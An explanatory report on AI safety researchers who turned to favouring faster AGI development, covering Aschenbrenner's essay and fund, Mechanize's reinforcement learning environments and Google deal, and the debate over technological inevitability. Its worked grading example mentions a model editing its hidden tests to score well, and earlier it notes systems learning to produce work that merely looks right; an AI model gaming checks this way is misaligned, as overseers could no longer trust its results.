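# AI safety researchers who came to favour faster or competitive development of AGI

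## Who are these researchers, and what did they turn to?

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. Since 2024 a few people who trained in the field, worked in it or were supported by its grants have argued in public for building advanced AI sooner, or for beating a rival country to it. Some have started businesses and funds that do well if AI advances quickly. The best known of these people is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. In June 2024 he published a book-length essay, *Situational Awareness*, and launched a hedge fund of the same name. The other main case is that of Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who left the research institute Epoch AI in April 2025 to found Mechanize, a start-up whose stated aim is to automate the whole economy.

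These researchers are few, but they get more attention than their number would suggest. They believe that machines able to do most human work are coming and will change nearly everything. Few people outside the AI safety community (the researchers, organisations and donors who work to reduce catastrophic risk from AI) believed this when that community took shape. The belief led these researchers to favour faster or competitive development of AGI, a conclusion that much of the community had hoped nobody would draw.

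### What the field worries about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do, though definitions vary. In *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit*, a Fortune magazine profile of Aschenbrenner, Goldman (2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence, a standard that depends on whose intelligence is meant. AGI would differ from a very good tool because it could do AI research, including helping to design its own successor. Many in the field expect this to lead quickly to superintelligence, meaning AI far more able than any person.

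An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Such a loss could happen even if people survive but can never again decide their own course, for instance under a tyranny that uses AI to make revolt impossible. Survivors could rebuild after a war or pandemic that killed millions, but humanity could not recover from an existential catastrophe, so someone who puts the odds at only a few per cent may still think it the most important problem there is.

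Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard technique for chatbots, the model produces several answers, people mark the ones they prefer, and training makes similar answers more likely. The technique depends on those people being able to tell a good answer from a bad one. They can judge a recipe or a short letter, but they may fail with a million lines of code or a plan in a science that the model understands better than they do. A system could then learn to produce work that merely looks right. Besides alignment, AI safety covers the theft and misuse of models, law and policy, and forecasts of when dangerous abilities will arrive.

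Capabilities work mainly aims to make AI systems able to do more, through bigger training runs, better algorithms or new tasks to train on. People in AI safety often treat it as the opposite of what they do, because it brings dangerous systems closer. But much work serves both safety and capabilities. A hard mathematics test can give governments early warning of what models can do and also give laboratories a target. Epoch AI, which studies trends in machine learning and builds such tests, does work of this kind. Aschenbrenner drew on its data for his essay.

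Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to work out, using evidence and argument, how to do the most good with their money and careers. They try to give a stranger's welfare the same weight as a neighbour's, and many extend this to people not yet born. Extinction would prevent all future generations from existing, so this reasoning led a large part of the movement to focus on existential risk, and therefore on AI. The movement only partly overlaps with AI safety, since many effective altruists work on malaria or farm animals and many AI safety researchers want nothing to do with effective altruism. According to Goldman, Aschenbrenner co-founded the effective altruism chapter at Columbia University, where he enrolled at 15 and graduated at 19.

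### Who pays for it

Open Philanthropy was the largest charitable funder of AI safety for most of the field's short history. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 and said its mission was unchanged (Coefficient Giving, 2025). According to the watchdog site InfluenceWatch, nearly all its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

This money helped Epoch AI grow. Open Philanthropy's *Epoch — General Support (2022)* records its first large grant, $1.96 million in June 2022, under the focus area "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". Epoch AI's *Our Funding* lists three more, which bring the total to about $13.2 million, and dates the last, for $4,132,488, to April 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give, lists a grant of exactly the same amount in *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)*, but dates it to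 February 2025. These are almost certainly the same grant, and on either date it came before Mechanize. Good Ventures describes its purpose as research on the trajectory and impact of AI, again under the focus area of AI risk, so the funder counted forecasting as work on AI risk, whether or not the forecasters did.

The funder continued to support Epoch AI after the departures. A later version of Epoch's *Our Funding* lists $8.5 million from the same funder in April 2025, the month Mechanize launched, and another $22.7 million in October 2026. The 2026 grant is better evidence that the funder was still willing to support Epoch, since it may well have settled the 2025 grant before hearing the news.

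Epoch also has individual donors. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave it $600,000 in January 2025. Epoch reports that it received $200,000 from Aschenbrenner that same month through Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, to pilot a new benchmark. Carl Shulman, a forecaster who by then worked at Aschenbrenner's fund, is also a donor. The people in the two main cases therefore belonged to the same small community, and money passed from one side to the other three months before Mechanize was founded. Even so, Aschenbrenner calls for tight security and serious alignment work on the way to AGI, while Mechanize's founders reject much of the case for caution.

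The field briefly had a second very rich patron in Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He gave hundreds of millions of dollars to causes that included research on AI governance. He gave partly through the FTX Future Fund, where Aschenbrenner worked on a small team with William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism. The fund collapsed along with FTX in November 2022. Some of the fund's money was later found to have come from what Goldman describes as the looting of customers' accounts, though she says no evidence suggests the fund's staff knew.

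The third source of pay is the AI laboratories, which employ safety researchers alongside the much larger staffs who build the models. OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team in 2023 to work on steering systems too clever for people to check, and Aschenbrenner joined it. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, officially for leaking internal information, an account he disputes. Within weeks both of the team's leaders had left and OpenAI had dissolved the team. The arrangement was awkward from the start, because safety researchers at a laboratory are paid by a firm that is racing to build the thing they worry about.

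### Who counts

A workable test is that the person must first have documented training, employment or funding in AI safety, as the field's funders understood the term. They must later have publicly argued for faster or competitive AGI development, or have founded or helped run a business or fund that depends on AI progress and whose purpose is not safety. The test relies on what people did because what they privately believed at each stage mostly cannot be checked.

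The second part covers three different turns, and a person can make one without the others.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil turned to speeding up automation. Mechanize, the company they founded, builds reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated work tasks with an automatic grader. A model attempts a task, the grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The founders presented this as a way to fully automate the economy as soon as possible, an aim that does not require one country to get there first.

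Aschenbrenner's essay is about a national race, in which one state tries to reach AGI or superintelligence before a rival does. He wanted the United States to stay ahead of China and get there first. A person could want that and still wish that both countries would go more slowly.

Aschenbrenner's fund bought shares in companies that stood to gain from AI, such as chip makers and power suppliers, and backed the chip start-up MatX. According to The Straits Times' *Who is Leopold Aschenbrenner and why is Wall Street watching?*, it sold most of its listed shares at the end of July 2026, after a sharp fall in AI stocks, but kept private investments that include a stake in the AI laboratory Anthropic. An investor can bet that AI will advance without wanting it to. Buying listed shares from another investor gives the company no money, though a private investment can. Aschenbrenner's friend Sholto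 Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, suggested to Goldman that the fund is also a way to earn a credible voice in finance by backing a forecast with money.

Taking a safety job at an AI laboratory does not meet the test. Hundreds of people have done so, usually reasoning that the firm will build the system with or without them and that somebody inside should try to make it safe. They may be wrong, and their work may make the firm more respectable and its products easier to sell. But their job is to reduce the risk, and they have not called for faster development. Aschenbrenner did not meet the test when OpenAI fired him, but he did two months later because of what he published and founded.

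Anthropic's founders are hard to classify. They were former OpenAI staff, several of them safety researchers, who started the company in 2021, and it builds some of the most capable models in the world. They gave safety as their reason for building at the frontier, so the test excludes them. A reader who thinks Anthropic's business undermines that reason will want a different test, which would make the list much longer.

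On the narrower reading five people pass clearly.

| Person | Earlier role | Tie to the field's money | Later role | Date of the turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matthew Barnett | Researcher at Epoch AI | Epoch's main funder was Open Philanthropy | Co-founder of Mechanize | April 2025 |
| Tamay Besiroglu | Co-founder of Epoch AI | As for Barnett | Co-founder of Mechanize, later at Google DeepMind | April 2025 |
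| Ege Erdil | Researcher at Epoch AI | As for Barnett | Co-founder of Mechanize | April 2025 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | FTX Future Fund, then OpenAI's superalignment team | Bankman-Fried's philanthropy, then a laboratory salary | Author of *Situational Awareness* and founder of the fund | June 2024 |
| Carl Shulman | AI forecaster and governance researcher | Donor to Epoch AI | Director of research at Aschenbrenner's fund | By January 2025 |

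Besiroglu lists both of his founding roles on his Manifund profile. Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026) reports that his LinkedIn page dates his move to Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, to August 2026. The article relays a Business Insider story that Google had completed a deal for Mechanize's staff. The Next Web's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* explains that Google has previously hired young companies' key people and licensed their technology, which avoids the antitrust scrutiny that an outright purchase would attract.

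Shulman is on the list only because of his post at the fund, which is not evidence that he wants AGI sooner. Goldman describes him as having deep ties to AI safety.

### Did they turn at all?

The word "turn" describes their careers better than their opinions, and people who know the field disagree about whether some of them ever held the views they supposedly abandoned.

The doubt is strongest for the Mechanize founders. Epoch AI describes its mission as evidence-based discussion of AI's drivers, progress and consequences, and a person can do that work well without fearing those consequences. Barnett was also open about his views, so anyone at Epoch or among its donors who read him would have known them. On 11 February 2025, two months before Mechanize launched, he published an essay arguing that the standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions. He had been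 writing in favour of freedom for AIs since the previous December. He has also argued against delay on the grounds that billions of people would die of old age during a pause of several decades, and that earlier medical advances might have saved some of them.

Aschenbrenner's job on a team set up to make superintelligence safe makes a real change of view seem more plausible in his case, but he was already raising the themes of his essay before he left OpenAI. A former colleague told Goldman that Aschenbrenner had previewed them in a talk at a company-wide meeting, and while still employed there he wrote a memo calling the firm's defences against theft by foreign actors "egregiously insufficient". His critics in the field say that he sold out. It is at least as likely that he kept his premises about how fast AI would advance and how much it would matter, but reached a different conclusion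 about policy than his colleagues did.

Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, was close to these events and did describe a change of mind. He wrote in April 2025 that he had helped to start the institute to gather evidence about AI and its risks, and that he had grown more sceptical of the risks as he learned more. He also said that on balance he favours faster development. Taken literally, the test would make him a sixth name on the list, though a marginal one, because he has founded no company to hasten AI and he stayed at Epoch when the other three left.

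## How did Epoch AI staff come to found Mechanize, and what became of it?

Jaime Sevilla, Tamay Besiroglu and five colleagues started Epoch AI in April 2022 to study when and how "transformative" AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did. In *Announcing Epoch*, they planned to collect data on two decades of machine learning and extrapolate the trends, and to build forecasting models with methods from economics and statistics. They had already published figures for the computing power used to train more than a hundred AI models.

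The founders wanted their forecasts to help grantmakers, policymakers and technical researchers decide what to do about AI, and a footnote cited an essay on why the speed of AI's development matters for alignment. Epoch described Open Philanthropy, which funded it, as a close collaborator, and Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy advised the institute. In its impact report for 2022, Epoch listed thirteen staff, some of them part-time, and said its purpose was to improve governance of the coming economic transition. It also proposed to study what could influence AI progress, but took no position on whether that progress should be faster or slower.

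Epoch AI now describes itself as "decidedly neutral" on whether AI progress is good for the world, and says its staff are split. It accepts that many of its projects may help advance the technology, but says it chooses them for what the public can learn from them. A donor worried about AI risk could reasonably have funded this research in 2022, since anyone planning for a danger wants to know when to expect it. But Epoch's forecasts were just as useful to someone who wanted to profit from AI or speed it up.

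Besiroglu was one of Epoch's seven founders and its associate director, and he worked on the economics of computing. He had previously led strategy at the forecasting site Metaculus and worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that studied existential risk. Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil joined Epoch later as researchers. Another founder, Lennart Heim, went on to a career in AI governance, leading research on computing power at a policy centre within RAND, an American research institute.

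### The launch

The three founders announced their company on 17 April 2025. Barnett had already left Epoch. Dyos (2025) reports in *A tech founder is getting skewered online* that Erdil wrote that he and Besiroglu would stay "for another month or so". So for some weeks, two employees of a neutral research institute were publicly committed to a business with a stake in its findings.

In *Announcing Mechanize Inc*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) said their company would build simulated workplaces, benchmarks and training data to automate the whole economy. They expected most of AI's value to come from ordinary work rather than from "geniuses in a data center", echoing a phrase that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, uses for superhuman AI researchers. The models of the time were unreliable and could not carry out long plans without going off course, so Mechanize would supply the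 practice they lacked. Besiroglu said the company would begin with white-collar work, which does not require robots.

To show how large their market could be, the founders put the total annual pay of American workers at about $18 trillion and that of all the world's workers at about $60 trillion. They did not explain how they reached either number. AIM Research's *This AI Startup Isn’t Helping Workers It’s Planning To Replace Them* credits the American figure to FRED, the economic database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis, but otherwise repeats the founders' wording, so it is weak support. Both numbers look like labour's share of total income. $18 trillion is about 60 per cent of an American economy of some $30 trillion, and $60 trillion is a little over half of a world economy of some $110 trillion. If so, "pay" includes employers' pension and insurance contributions and part of what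 the self-employed earn, as well as wages.

However it is derived, the $60 trillion figure is what people are now paid for their work. It is a fair measure of how much would change under full automation, but a company that sells automation could collect only a small part of it. If machines did the same work, competition among their sellers would push prices down towards the cost of running them, and customers would keep much of the saving. Mechanize would also sell only one of the inputs needed to make such machines.

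The investors included Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the code-hosting site GitHub; Daniel Gross, who often invests with him; Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe; the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel; Sholto Douglas of Anthropic; and Marcus Abramovitch. Website Planet, repeating a list from TechCrunch, also names Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, but he is not on Mechanize's own list. An investment by Dean would be relevant to Google's later deal with the company, but one second-hand list is not enough to confirm it.

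### How a graded task trains a model

Mechanize sells its reinforcement learning environments to what it calls "the leading AI labs", without naming any of them. It does not train models itself and plans no product for the public. According to The Next Web, each environment consists of a prompt, a working codebase and a grader.

In a hypothetical example, a laboratory wants its model to get better at repairing software. Mechanize's engineers write the code for an online bookshop, about 300 files, and plant a fault that charges customers twice for delivery if they change address at the checkout. In the prompt, the engineers describe the complaint much as a manager would and ask the model to fix the fault. The model works in a sealed copy of the shop's computer system, where it can open files, edit them and run the program.

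The grader runs twelve tests hidden from the model. One replays the complaint, two check the invoice and the refund, and nine check that the rest of the shop still works. An attempt scores 1 if it passes all twelve and 0 otherwise.

The model makes eight attempts, each on a fresh copy. The attempts differ because a language model chooses its words partly at random. In six of them, the model subtracts the extra charge on the checkout page. The page looks right but the invoice and the refund are still wrong, so these attempts pass ten tests and score 0. In the other two, the model finds and repairs the function that adds the delivery charge again at every change of address, and scores 1. The average score is 0.25.

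The laboratory's training program then adjusts the model to make the better attempts more likely. A large model has billions of adjustable numbers, but one, *z*, is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the model traces the fault with probability *p* = 1/(1 + e^−*z*), so that a 25 per cent chance corresponds to *z* = −1.10. Each attempt changes *z* by the attempt's score minus the average score, multiplied by the slope, which is how fast the logarithm of that attempt's probability rises as *z* rises. The slope is 1 − *p*, or 0.75, for tracing the fault and −*p*, or −0.25, for patching the page.

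| Approach | Attempts | Score | Score minus average | Slope | Push per attempt | Total push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traces the fault | 2 | 1 | +0.75 | +0.75 | +0.5625 | +1.125 |
| Patches the page | 6 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | +0.0625 | +0.375 |

The pushes add up to 1.5, an average of 0.1875 over the eight attempts. If the program moves *z* by that average, *z* rises to −0.91 and the chance of tracing the fault rises from 25 to about 29 per cent. The failed attempts help too, because pushing the model away from patching makes tracing more likely. With average luck, the chance reaches about 50 per cent after five rounds and 76 per cent after ten. Laboratories use more elaborate rules based on the same principle. They run thousands of tasks like the bookshop one in the hope that the model will get into the habit of looking for causes and apply it to code it has never seen.

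What the model learns depends heavily on the grader. If the engineers had left out the invoice and refund tests, all eight attempts would have scored 1, every difference from the average would have been zero, and the model would have gone on patching pages. If they had given partial credit, with a patch earning ten-twelfths of a point, the first push would have been a sixth as large. And if a careless grader lets the model find and edit the tests, the attempts that do so will score well and training will make cheating more common.

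The difficulty of the task also matters. In this example the average push is *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when the model succeeds half the time and falls below 0.01 when it succeeds once in a hundred attempts. The model learns nothing from a task it always fails or always passes. The engineers therefore need to know which tasks current models can almost do, and they need new tasks as the models improve.

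### From measuring AI to training it

Epoch's work already included finding out what models can almost do. A benchmark for coding agents, like a training environment, needs a task, a place to work and a grader. Evaluators publish the score or use it to compare models, while a laboratory training a model uses it to decide which behaviour to reinforce. Writing a hard task with a reliable automatic grader is most of the work for either purpose.

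Training environments still differ from benchmarks in some ways. A benchmark may need only a few hundred tasks, and its makers try to keep them out of training, because a model's score is unreliable if it has practised on the test. Training takes far more tasks and many attempts at each, so the grader has to be fast and cheap to run. The grader also has to be hard to exploit, because training rewards the model for finding its weaknesses, whereas someone running a benchmark can read through a few hundred unusual results by hand. Moving from benchmarks to environments therefore takes substantial engineering, but the hardest skill, deciding what counts as good work and getting a program to recognise it, carries over.

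Epoch's client list shows how close the two trades are. Epoch AI developed FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, with OpenAI, under an arrangement that later caused a dispute. In 2025 it built a software engineering benchmark for METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own. The same year it studied how reinforcement learning was scaling for an arm of the investment firm Sequoia Capital. Its listed work for OpenAI in 2026 includes a "verifier", or grader, for FrontierMath's open problems. Epoch does not say what OpenAI wanted the verifier for, but OpenAI could in principle use one to train a model as well as to test it.

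None of this proves that Mechanize used Epoch's test questions or private data. The founders would not have needed them, because they had spent years learning where models fail, and laboratories pay for that knowledge when they buy an environment.

Mechanize went on making benchmarks. *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, describes GBA Eval, which the company released in May 2026. It gives a coding agent 24 hours to write a Game Boy Advance emulator from scratch, meaning a program that imitates the early-2000s handheld console closely enough to run its games. The task is long and intricate, but a program can check much of the result against the real console's fixed behaviour. Mechanize argued that existing public tests sometimes overstate and sometimes understate how well models write software. According to 智东西, laboratories use the results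 from the company's simulated workplaces both to train models and to evaluate them.

The need for a grader also limits the founders' larger ambition. In April 2025 they promised environments for tasks "that lack clear criteria for success", for coordinating with other people and for changing plans when something goes wrong. A year later the company was still concentrating on software engineering, which The Next Web says it picked because code can be graded. A test can establish whether a refund is correct, but it is much harder to write one for whether a manager handled a quarrel well or a lawyer was right to advise a client to settle. In its first year the company tested its plan only where grading is easiest, though it may yet find ways to grade harder cases, perhaps with other models as judges.

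### The money and the Google deal

In April 2026 Mechanize announced that it had raised $9.1 million. *Google's $1.5 Billion AI Coding Play Could Escalate Its Fight With OpenAI* (Gonzales, 2026) gives the valuation as $500 million "post-money", meaning that it includes the new cash. The investors therefore bought a little under 2 per cent of the company, and the $500 million is extrapolated from the price of that stake. It is stronger evidence of what a few well-informed people would pay for a share than of what anyone would pay for the whole company. By then the backers also included Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora.

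On 5 August Business Insider reported, citing four unnamed people, that Google was discussing a deal with Mechanize worth more than $1.5 billion. Both companies declined to comment, and nearly all later coverage of the talks rests on that report. Under the reported deal, Google would hire some of Mechanize's roughly 35 staff and take a non-exclusive licence to its technology, so Mechanize could go on licensing the same technology to Google's rivals. Mechanize would continue as a separate company and keep ownership of what it had built.

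Google sought the deal because many in the industry thought its coding agents were worse than Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both of which businesses had adopted in large numbers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026).

In a similar deal in July 2025, Google agreed to pay about $2.4 billion to license technology from the coding start-up Windsurf and hire its chief executive, a co-founder and a small group of staff. Google took no stake in the company, according to Bloomberg's *Google Is Said to Pay $2.4 Billion for Windsurf Assets, Talent* (2025). In May 2026, it agreed to pay the start-up Contextual AI roughly $100 million in a deal that brought more than 20 researchers to Google DeepMind, according to Bloomberg's *Google Hires Staff From AI Startup Contextual In Licensing Deal* (2026).

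The Mechanize deal had gone through by 12 September, when Benzinga's *Google Boosts AI Coding Armory by Completing Mechanize AI Talent Deal* (2026) and Sina reported it. More than ten Mechanize engineers had reportedly moved to Google DeepMind, as Besiroglu had in August. On 25 August Gonzales wrote that neither side had announced an agreement, so Besiroglu may well have changed employer before the public knew there was a deal.

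The final price is not known. Sina states that the financial terms are now public but gives only the $1.5 billion figure from the earlier talks, which suggests a translation error. If Google paid close to that, the price was roughly $100 million for each person who moved, including the licence, compared with less than $5 million per person in the Contextual deal. The gap may mean that Google valued Mechanize's technology far more highly than Contextual's, or that the final price was well below the one discussed in August.

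According to Sina, the new recruits work mainly on midtraining, a stage between a model's first training on an enormous mass of text and the final tuning that turns it into a usable product. Developers use it to strengthen particular abilities, such as writing code. This is plainly capabilities work, and Besiroglu now does it as an employee of one of the world's largest AI developers, whereas before he sold to such firms.

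Guive Assadi took over as chief executive of what remained of Mechanize, which expects to continue its other business. If the company had about 35 people in early August and lost more than ten, he started with two dozen at most. It is unclear where Barnett and Erdil went. Sina writes that Mechanize has lost its founding team, which would fit all three founders having left, but it places only Besiroglu at Google.

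## Would full automation arrive just as soon without them?

Mechanize's founders respond to people who want them to stop by arguing that others would automate the economy anyway. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) made this case in *The future of AI is already written*, almost six months after they launched the company. They defended a strong version of technological determinism, the view that technologies arrive in much the same order and form whatever individuals choose. They compared humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which still reaches the bottom if people put barriers in its way.

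### The argument

The founders reason roughly as follows:

1. Inventions depend on earlier inventions. Nobody could build a telescope before somebody had learned to grind lenses. The founders call this web of dependencies the "tech tree" and think that people discover it rather than design it.
2. Once the prerequisites exist, somebody soon makes the invention, and often several people make it independently.
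3. Attempts to suppress a technology fail if it gives its users a large, quick advantage and has no good substitute.
4. AI that replaces workers is a technology of this kind. A country that refuses it will fall behind the rest, and tools that only assist workers will lose out to agents that do the whole job.
5. Full automation will therefore happen, and the only real choice is whether to hasten it or wait for others to start it.

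Most of their historical examples concern independent invention and failed bans. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain first ran their jet engines about a month apart in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. In AI, the founders infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train GPT-4 existed only from about 2020. OpenAI trained the model in 2022.

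They find the same pattern in whole societies. When Cortés arrived in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and professional armies.

Some past attempts to restrict technologies failed. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored the printing press but did not contain Protestantism. Britain outlawed the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, a policy that collapsed within five years.

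### Testing the steps

Some inventions depend on others, but that leaves much of the order open. Lens grinding has to come before the telescope, but two inventions that do not need each other can come in either order. Five inventions that each need only electricity could arrive in 120 different orders. Luke Drago, who co-founded the AI start-up Workshop Labs, builds on this point in *Technocalvinism*, a section-by-section reply to the founders. He argues that tools for defending computers need not come after tools for attacking them. Deliberately bringing the safer technology forward is known as differential technological development. Drago thinks governments did this when they subsidised renewable energy for years before it could compete with coal and oil, and again when the United States went to the Moon long before any market would have paid for it.

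The double inventions support a narrower conclusion than the founders draw. If Bell had fallen ill in 1876, Gray would probably have produced a telephone at about the same time. *Progression of the Inevitable* gives many more cases, including five inventors of the electric telegraph. But such a list leaves out inventions that nobody made, and most of the things on it are ones that many people were already trying to make. It also does not explain why so many people were working on the same problem.

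Drago offers counterexamples. The Greeks built a geared astronomical computer in the second century BC, and nothing as complex appeared again until at least the fourteenth century AD. Builders lost the knowledge of how to make Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years. The peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but not on carts. The founders cite the wheel as an invention that separate civilisations converged on, and the toys partly support this, since the idea did arise independently. Some historians attribute the lack of carts to a lack of suitable draught animals, but Drago doubts this because people could have pushed wheelbarrows. Whatever the reason, these societies had the wheel and did not use it for transport, and full automation depends on use as much as on invention.

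GPT-4 is a weak example too, because it depended on people's decisions as well as on chips. Google published the design behind today's language models when keeping it secret might have been more profitable, and OpenAI began as a non-profit with a billion dollars from donors who expected no return. Drago believes that choices like these brought general AI decades closer. He does not show how he reached that estimate, but if the true figure is even a tenth as large, a handful of people moved the date by years. That would count against the determinists, and also against anyone who thinks a firm like Mechanize is too small to matter.

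The founders take nuclear power and human cloning most seriously as apparent counterexamples. They reply that nuclear power was easy to give up because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectricity do the same job at a similar cost. They consider nuclear weapons the proper test, since these have no substitute and states kept building them despite efforts at control. Cloning, they say, would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage, and it has been feasible for only about one generation. These are fair replies. AI gives an advantage much sooner than cloning and has no obvious substitute, so the restraint that worked on cloning may well fail on AI.

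The same cases also count against the founders' argument. The near-halt in US nuclear plant construction affected which fuels Americans burned for decades. Policy can also determine whether a substitute exists, as the subsidies for renewables showed. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, while many others with the industry to build them do not, partly because of international controls. The founders concede that delay or regulation "may be possible" even for a decisive technology.

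Drago complains that the founders' position is unfalsifiable, because they can dismiss any technology that people did restrain as not decisive. This is a little unfair, since the founders name conditions (a quick payoff, a large advantage, no substitute) that anyone could check in advance. A better complaint is that few technologies have met all these conditions, so the claim rests on a handful of cases, the most important being nuclear weapons.

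The remaining question is whether agents will outcompete tools. The founders give the example of cleaning, where a person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, but a factory could turn out a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. Drago answers that AI tools for workers are more useful than agents today and have more potential customers, so they could improve faster. Like the founders, he has a commercial interest, since Workshop Labs is developing AI models that work for individual people, and he admits that he cannot guarantee success. The founders are probably right in the long run, because the advantage of tools depends on weaknesses in agents that laboratories are spending heavily to remove.

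Even so, a country could reserve some work for people by law, and it would fall behind only if its rivals did not do the same. In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objects that the founders ignore the possibility that humanity will get better at acting together. A civilisation that could do so, Kulveit says, could choose which technologies to develop. Much of the pressure the founders describe comes from competition, so an agreement that rivals could check would relieve much of it, though nobody knows whether governments could reach one for AI.

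### Whether, when and in what form

"Inevitable" can mean that full automation will happen eventually, around a particular time, or in a particular form. The founders' evidence is mostly about whether it will happen at all. If machines can eventually do all human work more cheaply, and no catastrophe comes first, it is hard to imagine every country refusing them for ever.

Even if full automation is inevitable, its date may not be. Something certain to happen by 2100 could happen in 2035 or 2095. The founders must assume that the date can change, since otherwise nobody could hasten automation. Their own concession about delay also suggests that it can.

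The form a technology takes is even less settled. Household refrigerators could have run on gas, and MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* attributes their electric motors to the electricity industry's influence over consumers' choices. Some kind of refrigerator may have been inevitable, but the electric one was not. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply from a writer who accepts a good deal of technological determinism, uses the end of the British Empire to make the same point. Britain was bound to lose its large colonies because governing them from so far away cost too much. But Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while independence in India displaced millions and killed hundreds of thousands.

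That writer sees determinism as a reason to worry. Economic conditions do shape societies, and governments funded by oil or minerals often neglect their citizens because they do not need the citizens' work. Full automation could put every government in that position. People would then have to rely on the kindness of rulers, or on whatever power they could keep when nobody needed their labour.

In an article from early 2025, which Drago quotes, Barnett guessed that there was a one in three chance of human wages falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within a century. The founders expect people to live on investments, welfare and charity instead, and they point out that rich countries already redistribute income on a large scale. They may be right, but technological progress does not guarantee it. Citizens and governments would have to choose to share the wealth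 and continue doing so.

Some critics argue that single events can redirect history. senyakk, in *Human agency at stake*, answers a colleague who argued that a few people at a few moments have outsized effects, so technological history branches rather than converges. The usual example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. He may have prevented a nuclear war, but the missiles existed whatever he decided. His case therefore shows how much one person can affect the use of a technology, but very little about whether people would have invented it.

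Senyakk thinks accidents mostly change the timing. Cornelius Drebbel built a navigable submarine in 1620, and almost two centuries passed before anybody used such vessels in combat. On this view, automation will come unless a catastrophe sets humanity back, but where it comes, how fast and for whose benefit remain open. That fits the historical record better than the founders' version. A delay of two centuries also spans the whole lives of several generations, so it would have mattered to them.

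### What one supplier changes

Even if the date of full automation can be changed, Mechanize might have little effect on it, because training environments are only one input to AI progress and many other firms sell them.

Barber and Denain consulted 18 people at environment start-ups and AI developers for an article in Epoch AI's newsletter. They describe a growing, largely hidden market but give no total for its size. The largest figure they cite comes from The Information, which reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter. A single task usually costs between $200 and $2,000, though a very complex software task occasionally costs as much as $20,000. Exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five.

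These are small sums beside the cost of computing power. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. They also report Mechanize's own estimate that a laboratory uses about $2,400 of computing power per task in training. A poor task bought for $200 could therefore waste twelve times its price in computing power. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) argue that laboratories should buy a few carefully engineered tasks rather than many cheaper, less informative ones.

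A laboratory that lost Mechanize could buy reinforcement learning (RL) environments from many other companies. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* lists Mechanize with Habitat, DeepTune, Fleet, Vmax, Turing, Preference Model, Bespoke Labs and Veris.ai, among many others. Older data companies such as Mercor and Surge have also entered the business, and *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (Riley, 2026) reported in July that Mercor had bought DeepTune. Laboratories also build environments themselves, partly to keep their training priorities secret. In *Don't Build an RL Environment Startup*, andersonbcdefg warns that free, open-source environments could undercut any seller whose product is not much better.

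Other evidence suggests that the founders would be hard to replace. People in the trade told Barber and Denain that quality control gets very hard as production grows, and one researcher thought the best builders were probably people who had made benchmarks "that actually get used". The founders' previous job was close to that. The sum that Google reportedly discussed paying also suggests that it did not think it could easily hire the same skills elsewhere. But that sum reflects what the deal was worth to a company that was behind in coding. A laboratory can catch up with its rivals without advancing the frontier, although it may push them to go faster.

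A rough estimate needs three numbers. Let *E* measure how sensitive AI progress is to the supply of good environments, so that *E* = 0.2 means that a 10 per cent cut in supply slows progress by 2 per cent. Let *M* be Mechanize's share of that supply, and *L* the number of years its rivals would need to fill the gap. Without Mechanize, progress would run at (1 − *E* × *M*) times its normal speed for *L* years and then return to normal. The field would remain *E* × *M* × *L* years behind, so this product is the time that Mechanize saves.

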